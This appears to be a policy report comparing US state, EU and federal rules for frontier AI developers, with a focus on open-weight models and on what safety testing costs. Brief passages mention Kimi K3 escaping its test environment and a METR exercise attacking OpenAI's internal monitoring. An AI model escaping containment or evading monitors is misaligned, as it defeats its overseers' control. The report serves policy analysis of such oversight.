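| EU AI Act: document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | About 10²³ | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, they can remove the documentation duties |
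| EU AI Act: test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | The same | No |

The state laws neither exempt open-weight models nor add duties for them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the full text, defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. An open-weight developer can obey the incident rule, because the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident and the law does not require it to monitor what people do with their copies.

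### Publishing, testing and asking permission

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, but a developer that promises tests in its framework must carry them out, because violating the framework can bring a $1 million penalty. One drawback is that this penalty gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

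New York's law closely follows California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and examines its internal controls, but does not have to test the model. Only the EU requires testing directly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and must document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

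None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so they don't create the approval queue that David Sacks predicted. The New York and Illinois laws come closest. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law provides for refusing it because a model is dangerous.

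In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. This does not delay the release either. However, under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may later request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall request would be the clearest case in current law of a demand that an open-weight developer cannot meet.

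### What SB 53 requires below the revenue line

Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report dangers. Companies that have never trained such a model have no duties under these provisions, whatever their revenue. Amodei has said that the law completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold, which is not quite accurate.

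In practice the difference is small. The basic report lists a website, a contact channel, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer that already publishes this in a model card, the usual document accompanying a release, has complied. Only large developers face the civil penalty, although employees can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. The law therefore spares smaller companies almost all of the expense, though Amodei's word "completely" overstates it.

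New York amended its law to adopt the same revenue threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing. That would have included a well-funded startup with no sales. It also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither rule. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Each of these changes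 helped smaller developers, and removing the distillation rule helped those that distill a leading developer's model.

### SB 1047 and the problem of other people's copies

Much of open developers' distrust of such laws comes from SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

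Two of its clauses caused most of the alarm. One required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model, which early drafts defined broadly enough to include copies on other people's computers. The other made the developer responsible for derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of the model, so a company that published weights would have had to guard against harm from versions made by strangers.

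Amendments solved the first problem by limiting the shutdown requirement in the final bill to models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. They solved the second only in part. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning a covered model would have become responsible for the result. Stripping out safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent cheap modifications from enabling mass harm. A court might have required only what was feasible at the time of release, but the developer could not have known this in advance, and it could not have withdrawn the weights if it guessed wrong.

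SB 53 dropped the shutdown and derivative clauses, a yearly audit, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It kept whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* also cites the influence of an expert report for the state that emphasised transparency. Illinois has since brought back the audit in a bill that only five legislators voted against, but none of the three states has brought back the other clauses.

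The new laws also place lighter requirements on people who modify open models. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, so a startup that fine-tunes someone else's weights does not qualify. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that safety bills too often assume that one company controls a product's distribution and later use. He credits open-source developers with correcting this assumption in recent California debates without abandoning the safety goals, but adds that doing so took technical and legal expertise. Small projects rarely have lawyers available to review bills.

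### Where the European exemption ends

The EU regulates far smaller models than the states do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than about 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

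The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the training-data summary. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. They must also allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and they may not charge for it. Many open-weight models fail these conditions. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers lose the exemption if their licence limits use to research, or requires companies to obtain a further licence once their users exceed a set number. Meta's Llama licences include such a requirement, with the threshold at 700 million monthly users.

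No part of the exemption applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The Commission's FAQ still described the exemption this way in spring 2026. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

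Open-weight developers above the threshold have the same duties as closed developers, but some are harder for them to perform. The guidelines require developers to assess and mitigate risks continuously for as long as a model is in use. Open-weight developers have to do most of this work before release.

A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Since the most advanced models keep improving, an open-weight developer whose model is well behind them may have a good case. But the developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for removing the classification.

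The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, which makes some allowance for openness. A company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This is probably easier for Meta, which declined to sign, than for a startup.

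### Eight developers

Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders usually have to estimate it. A common method is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. By this formula and the developers' own figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, DeepSeek-V3 about 3.3 × 10²⁴, Moonshot's Kimi K2 about 3 × 10²⁴, and OLMo 2 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Only the Llama model passed the European threshold, and none reached the American one. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may well have used more.

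| Developer | Revenue above $500 million? | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | All duties, for models above 10²⁶ | All duties, for models above 10²⁵ |
| Alibaba | Yes | The same, but harder to enforce | The same |
| Mistral | Probably not in 2025 | Basic duties at most, until its revenue passes the line | All duties above 10²⁵ |
| Reflection AI | Very probably not | Basic duties, if a model passes 10²⁶ | All duties above 10²⁵; below it, exempt from documentation if the licence qualifies |
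| Ai2 | No | None at the scale of its known models | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek | Uncertain | Depends on compute and revenue; hard to enforce | All duties above 10²⁵ or if designated |

Revenue has little to do with how much money a developer can raise. Moonshot's fundraising talks at a $50 billion valuation do not make it a large developer under these laws, because only sales count. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so Alibaba's AI division is a large developer and DeepSeek might be one, since the same founder controls DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer.

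Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes Chinese developers. A state attorney general could sue Moonshot but would struggle to collect a penalty because the company has few assets in the United States. Alibaba has more to lose because it runs cloud services there. The states cannot hold the American companies that host Chinese models responsible instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. The California and Illinois definitions also exclude them.

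The state laws' gap for imported models and the companies that host them weakens the theory that these laws protect closed labs from open competition. The laws bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but an American cloud company can offer a Chinese model without filing anything. Among open-weight developers, Meta and Nvidia are the most exposed to the state laws, and both can easily afford to comply.

EU law can cover more developers than the state laws. It applies to foreign developers, and the Commission's guidelines treat offering a model for download as one way of placing it on the market. Even if Kimi K3 took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. Mistral is probably the most exposed of the smaller companies, since it is based in the EU and the law there has no revenue threshold that would exempt it.

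### How a compute threshold ages

Legislators chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it roughly tracks capability, but that relationship has weakened. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that these operation counts include the training that follows the initial run. A commenter there infers that the largest models, such as Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

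If so, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, because one such model is enough. But the duty to publish a report with each release applies only to models above the threshold, so most of its 2026 models would have needed no report under SB 53, including some that were the world's best when released. An open-weight developer that approaches the frontier with fewer chips could escape the state laws entirely.

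A fixed computing threshold can become too broad or too narrow over time. According to Crowell, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the leaders of their time, and the threshold would cover harmless models from startups that simply bought more chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The threshold would then miss efficient models as dangerous as the ones it was meant to cover.

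The laws include some ways to correct which developers they cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, after consulting the open-source community and others, but only the legislature can amend the law. OpenAI has already asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The European Commission can adjust its threshold itself, and it can also designate models by capability, including efficient ones that fall below the threshold.

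### Regulating large companies instead of models

One response to this problem is to regulate companies by size and apply the rules to everything they build. The state laws already do this in part, since a revenue threshold determines who must publish a framework and hire an auditor. Much of the danger also depends more on the company than on any single model. Thieves can steal a lab's weights, and a lab can run a model internally for months before releasing it. A company-wide duty would cover these risks even for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is also easier to verify than compute, and a university or non-profit would know it was exempt without calculating anything.

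The $500 million revenue threshold has another advantage for open-weight developers. An open-weight startup usually earns less than a closed one with an equally capable model, so it will probably reach the threshold later.

The main objection to exempting developers with low revenue is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no safer if its developer gives it away. The legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Revenue also lags, since a company whose sales take off in January does not become a large developer until the following year, by which time it may have released several models.

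A threshold based on research spending would cover a lab that has raised billions and sold nothing, as New York's original act would have. It would still miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. It would probably be better to place the expensive ongoing duties, such as frameworks and audits, on large companies, and to require smaller developers to run tests only when their models show dangerous capabilities. The EU's power to designate models works somewhat like this, but even a small developer must meet every systemic-risk duty once its model is designated.

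## The US federal review that exempts open-weight models

The state and European laws treat the most capable open-weight models much as they treat closed ones. The Trump administration's review of new models is voluntary and apparently covers only closed ones, so the cost and delay fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is evidence against the idea that testing is meant to burden open-weight developers.

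### The order of June 2026

The review is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, which is mainly about hacking, requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it early. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

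BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The public may wait longer than the 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model. But a developer that runs its own final tests during the same weeks loses little time.

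Participation is formally voluntary. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, it is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Two events that month gave closed developers reason to agree.

### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

An order to cut off access to a model works only against a closed developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls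 on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers had lost the models for nearly three weeks.

At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 and in late June offered it only to a small group of partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials were approving access customer by customer. The general release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had run additional tests and the Commerce Department had approved the launch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

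Both episodes took place before officials had finished the voluntary framework, so they are evidence of the government's power over closed developers but little evidence of how much the 30-day review burdens developers. The government played no part in a later delay, in September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' security concerns (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

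### What officials told companies on 4 August

Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies at the White House on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, so outsiders know it only from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

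Axios' *Scoop*, the fullest account, describes a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Officials did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The review will probably exclude many companies with less advanced systems, whether their models are open or closed. Officials from several agencies will carry out the review, and they asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the review more expensive for a developer, because it earns nothing from a finished model during the review.

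Models under review would also be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios, which does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the phrase to include the developer's own staff. If so, a closed lab would lose at least some internal use of its model during the review. If the limits apply only to government staff, they would protect the lab's secrets and burden it very little.

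### Which open models are exempt

Reports agree that open-weight models are outside the framework for now, but they describe the exemption differently. Axios reports the exclusion of open models without mentioning nationality. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, states that Chinese open-weight models will not face government testing either. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the exemption as covering American open-weight models.

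The accounts may be compatible. Xinhua also reports that only closed American models would go to the government for testing, which would leave out Chinese open models as well. Because the process is voluntary, Moonshot would have no reason to take part anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The article also lists separate measures the administration has considered for Chinese models, including a trade blacklist and a rule making American hosts liable for security breaches. Such measures could cut Chinese developers off from American customers even if the review doesn't cover them.

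The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, according to Mitchell. Xinhua reports that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

It is also unclear when the exemption begins. Axios reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". Before release, nobody outside the company can download the weights, so the model is in practice as closed as any other. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit their models.

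### Who bears the cost

The framework, as reported, resembles the last row of the worked example on raising rivals' costs, where only the leader has to pay 30 for a test. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

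Officials have not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that they saw little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can strip out, and that they wanted American companies to publish more open models. Yao (2026), in *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, adds that the government can make an arrangement with a closed developer because it controls its weights and release date, but nobody can make the same arrangement for a model that thousands of people have already modified. Nvidia and startup groups had also campaigned for open models in the weeks before.

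The framework exempts open-weight models, so it is a clear counterexample to the claim that safety testing burdens open-weight developers. The exemption depends on whether a model's weights are open, not on the developer's size. Nvidia would be exempt for an open model as good as Fable, but a startup with an equally good closed model would not be. Closed labs did not design the exemption, so it is poor evidence of what they wanted.

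### Review as a seal of approval

Nolan reports that some smaller and open-source labs fear the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer models the government has examined and switch to "government-approved" closed ones. Yao similarly says that early testing takes up closed developers' time and requires them to give up some confidentiality, but may also serve as a credential when they sell to government or to operators of critical infrastructure.

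Even a slight preference for reviewed services could cover the leader's cost of testing. In the worked example, the leader's price is about 40 and the test costs it 30. If buyers will pay 1.5 less for an unreviewed service than for a reviewed one, the leader recovers that 30. Any stronger preference leaves the leader better off than it was with no review and the small firms worse off, even though they pay nothing for the review. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens in any market where buyers treat an official check as a sign of quality.

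One provision of the June order could create such a preference. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and public authorities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If only closed models now count as covered, this help leads those buyers towards closed models. The trusted partners will also get to know the reviewed models before any others on the market.

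The effect may not be large so far. A seal of approval influences buyers only if they can see it, and the government publishes neither the benchmark nor a list of models that passed. The review measures dangerous cyber capability, so "covered" means that a model is good at hacking, which is a poor selling point for customers such as hospitals. Neither Nolan nor Yao names a customer who switched for this reason. MacCarthy, who wants open models reviewed, describes Chinese open models as widely used by American startups and enterprises even though no US agency has approved them. The concern would become serious if federal purchasing rules began to require a review that open-weight developers could not request. Letting these developers volunteer for review would remove most of the concern.

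### The case for including open models

MacCarthy would extend the same review to open models. He considers it "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. His premise is that open and closed models misbehave in similar ways. Cybersecurity researchers found that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

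The usual objection is that nobody can recall published weights. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that copies spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though criminals ignore the law, and that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary businesses would not want to use it.

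That answer is reasonable for businesses, but it does not help much against the few people who would use a model to build a weapon, since they would accept the inconvenience. The better argument for MacCarthy's side is that if weights are impossible to recall, a test can keep a dangerous open model from spreading only in the weeks before publication, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. Removable safeguards are not a decisive objection to such a review, because the June order's benchmark measures what a model can do, and that result remains informative after someone has removed the refusals.

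This reasoning applies to American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI, which could hand over a model before publishing it. It is much weaker for Moonshot. An American agency would probably see Moonshot's next model on the day everyone else did, and a failed test could keep the model off American cloud services but not off computers elsewhere. MacCarthy recognises this limit and proposes cooperation with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if access to its market depended on passing the tests, and that the exemption gives up this leverage.

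### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties and has no exemption for open weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

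| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay fees |
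| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Retain a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Under the bill, as under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes the weights may have to publish a second report, which is a small extra duty for open release.

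One of the sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, described the bill as covering only a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is true of most startups, which never train a model above 10²⁶ operations. But a startup that does would face stricter rules under this bill than under the state laws. California imposes no civil penalty on frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, while the federal bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day in every tier. The bill's revenue threshold for audits is also lower, at $50 million over three years. An open-weight startup with rich investors and modest sales could exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, and would then need the framework and yearly audit that the state laws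 don't require of it. The bill would also override those laws, according to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

According to the summary, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model at any tier if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would last 45 days at first, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Such an order could stop an open-weight developer from distributing a model further, but it would not retrieve copies already downloaded. The bill is therefore not the "ban in disguise" that Ramaswamy and Perault fear, though an order issued before release could keep the weights from the public for months.

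The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Whether the September accord reaches open releases

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though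 Trump called it morally binding.

On 3 December the White House published a schedule for the companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

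Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any exception for open weights. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so they appear to cover an open release by Meta or Nvidia if the model is advanced enough to count as frontier. The accord is broader in this respect than the August framework, which would exempt the same release. But a developer can monitor an open model only during training and on its own servers, and the accord as reported does not specify what an auditor should expect of the developer after the model is published. The standards due in January could settle that. Moonshot, Mistral, Reflection AI and Ai2 did not sign the accord and have made no such commitments.

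## What safety testing costs in money and time

Testing one frontier model thoroughly probably costs its developer between $1 million and $10 million. Either amount would be a tiny share of OpenAI's budget, but $10 million would be a tenth of the budget of a startup with $100 million. A month's delay can cost more than the tests. These figures are rough because developers seldom publish what they spend and many of the people who make estimates support or oppose a particular law.

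### Computing, specialists and outside evaluators

Computing costs are the best documented, because some researchers publish their actual bills. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models through nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. But running each test only once gives a noisy result. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that running each test eight times would raise the total to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. Harder tests cost more. The article puts one run of PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate twenty research papers, at about $9,500.

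Tests for dangerous capabilities can be much more expensive than these. UK AISI found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens in hacking tests than the usual limits allow. If every test needed that much, the $36,000 would become $360,000 to $1.8 million. Test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that to build a realistic hacking benchmark, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Several developers could share such a benchmark, at least until someone fixes the flaws.

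Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, takes computing and people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of its automated red-teaming took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. At $2.50 an hour, the rate the Hugging Face article assumes for the faster H100, that is at most $500,000, excluding the models that did the attacking. OpenAI also used four private red-teaming firms, as well as the non-profit SecureBio for biology and the security company Irregular for hacking, but it doesn't disclose what they charged. It brought 25 scientists and biosecurity experts together for two days to discuss future risks. At a consultant's rate of $3,000 a day, their time alone would be worth $150,000.

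Evaluators' budgets are a poor guide to the price of a test because they also cover research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, lists $500,000 for a team at the non-profit FAR.AI and $200,000 for a six-month project at Apart Research. Donations fund METR, while AI companies supply access and computing tokens, so developers do not pay the full cost of its work. Public money also funds some testing. The EU's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for help assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If commercial auditors replaced evaluators funded by donors and governments, developers' bills would rise even if the tests stayed the same.

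### Estimates of what the laws add

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, published the most detailed estimate in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The group estimated the cost of complying with the draft of the AI Act that it considered the most burdensome then under negotiation, counting only work beyond the red-teaming that developers already did. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimate included €362,500 for five employees working three months at San Francisco salaries, about €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total, €824,000, was 1.34% of the estimated investment in the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total was €1.4 million, but this was only 0.07% of the investment, which was 33 times larger.

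Several assumptions keep these percentages low. The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips as part of the investment, arguing that capital is the bottleneck. This gives €457 million for GPT-4, whereas the Hugging Face article puts frontier training runs at $50 million to $100 million. Measured against a training run, the added cost for GPT-4, about €1 million, would be 1 to 2% instead of 0.22%. The Future Society also allowed the outside evaluators only ten expert-days a month, for one to three months. In October 2026 METR described an exercise in which two people spent three weeks, or about thirty working days between them, attacking just OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The documentation figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated the cost of a different duty, for companies that sell high-risk AI systems.

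Rinehart (2025), an opponent of New York's RAISE Act, arrived at a lower figure in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He used several chatbots to estimate, from the bill's text, the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost $160,000 to $420,000. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used the figures to argue that the bill was burdensome. The estimates were based on a June 2025 version that still required outside audits, but they exclude auditors' fees and computing costs. Chatbot estimates are also weak evidence. An earlier Rinehart article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, called compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable" and compared chatbot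 estimates with official ones for three sets of AI rules. The chatbots' estimates were similar for initial costs but higher for continuing costs.

Most official figures cover duties other than frontier safety testing. Germany's statistics office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance with the AI Act would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. High-risk systems include hiring software, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of frontier testing.

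The yearly audit in Illinois has no established price. The industry group NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for such work. The complaint has some basis, since the European Commission is still deciding what qualifications outside evaluators should have. Scarce auditors could charge a lot at first, but even a $5 million audit would be less than 1% of revenue for any company the Illinois rule covers, since they all earn more than $500 million a year.

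### A high estimate for one model

No published estimate covers a programme as thorough as OpenAI's. The table below gives an estimate based on the figures above, using the expensive option each time. The numbers of outside organisations, in-house testers and software flaws are guesses.

| Part | When the cost arises | High estimate | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for capability tests | Each model | $1.8 million | Nine benchmarks, eight repetitions, 50 times the usual tokens |
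| Automated red-teaming | Each model | $1.0 million | 200,000 hours at $2.50, doubled for the attacking models |
| Unpublished software flaws | Each new hacking benchmark | $1.0 million | Ten at $100,000 |
| Outside red-teamers, biologists and hackers | Each model | $3.0 million | Six organisations at $500,000 |
| In-house testers | Each model | $2.3 million | Ten people for six months at $460,000 a year |
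| Documentation and legal work | Mostly once per company | $0.8 million | Rinehart's highest hours plus The Future Society's figure |
| Total | | $9.9 million | |

An audit and monitoring would cost extra, and the cost of monitoring grows with use. The total is consistent with the researcher Ben Cottier's estimate, in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. The low estimate is The Future Society's €824,000, or about $0.9 million.

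### What developers would spend anyway

The leading closed labs did much of this work before any law required it. Outside testing still depends on companies volunteering access to their models, according to Axios. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These companies have commercial reasons to test, since they lose business if a model leaks a customer's data or deletes files. A new law adds mainly paperwork and an audit for them.

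A developer that has done little testing would have to pay for the whole programme. In the worked example, the rule therefore raises the rivals' costs and barely changes the leader's, which is what critics of testing fear. But the rivals' costs were lower partly because they skipped tests that the leader paid for, and it is hard to see why the public should preserve that advantage if the rivals' models are as dangerous as the leader's.

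Working with outside testers also takes engineers' time. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI also did custom work for UK AISI, including prototypes of its safeguards and the option to switch some of them off. A company with fifty employees would find this work much harder to staff than OpenAI does.

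### What an open release adds and removes

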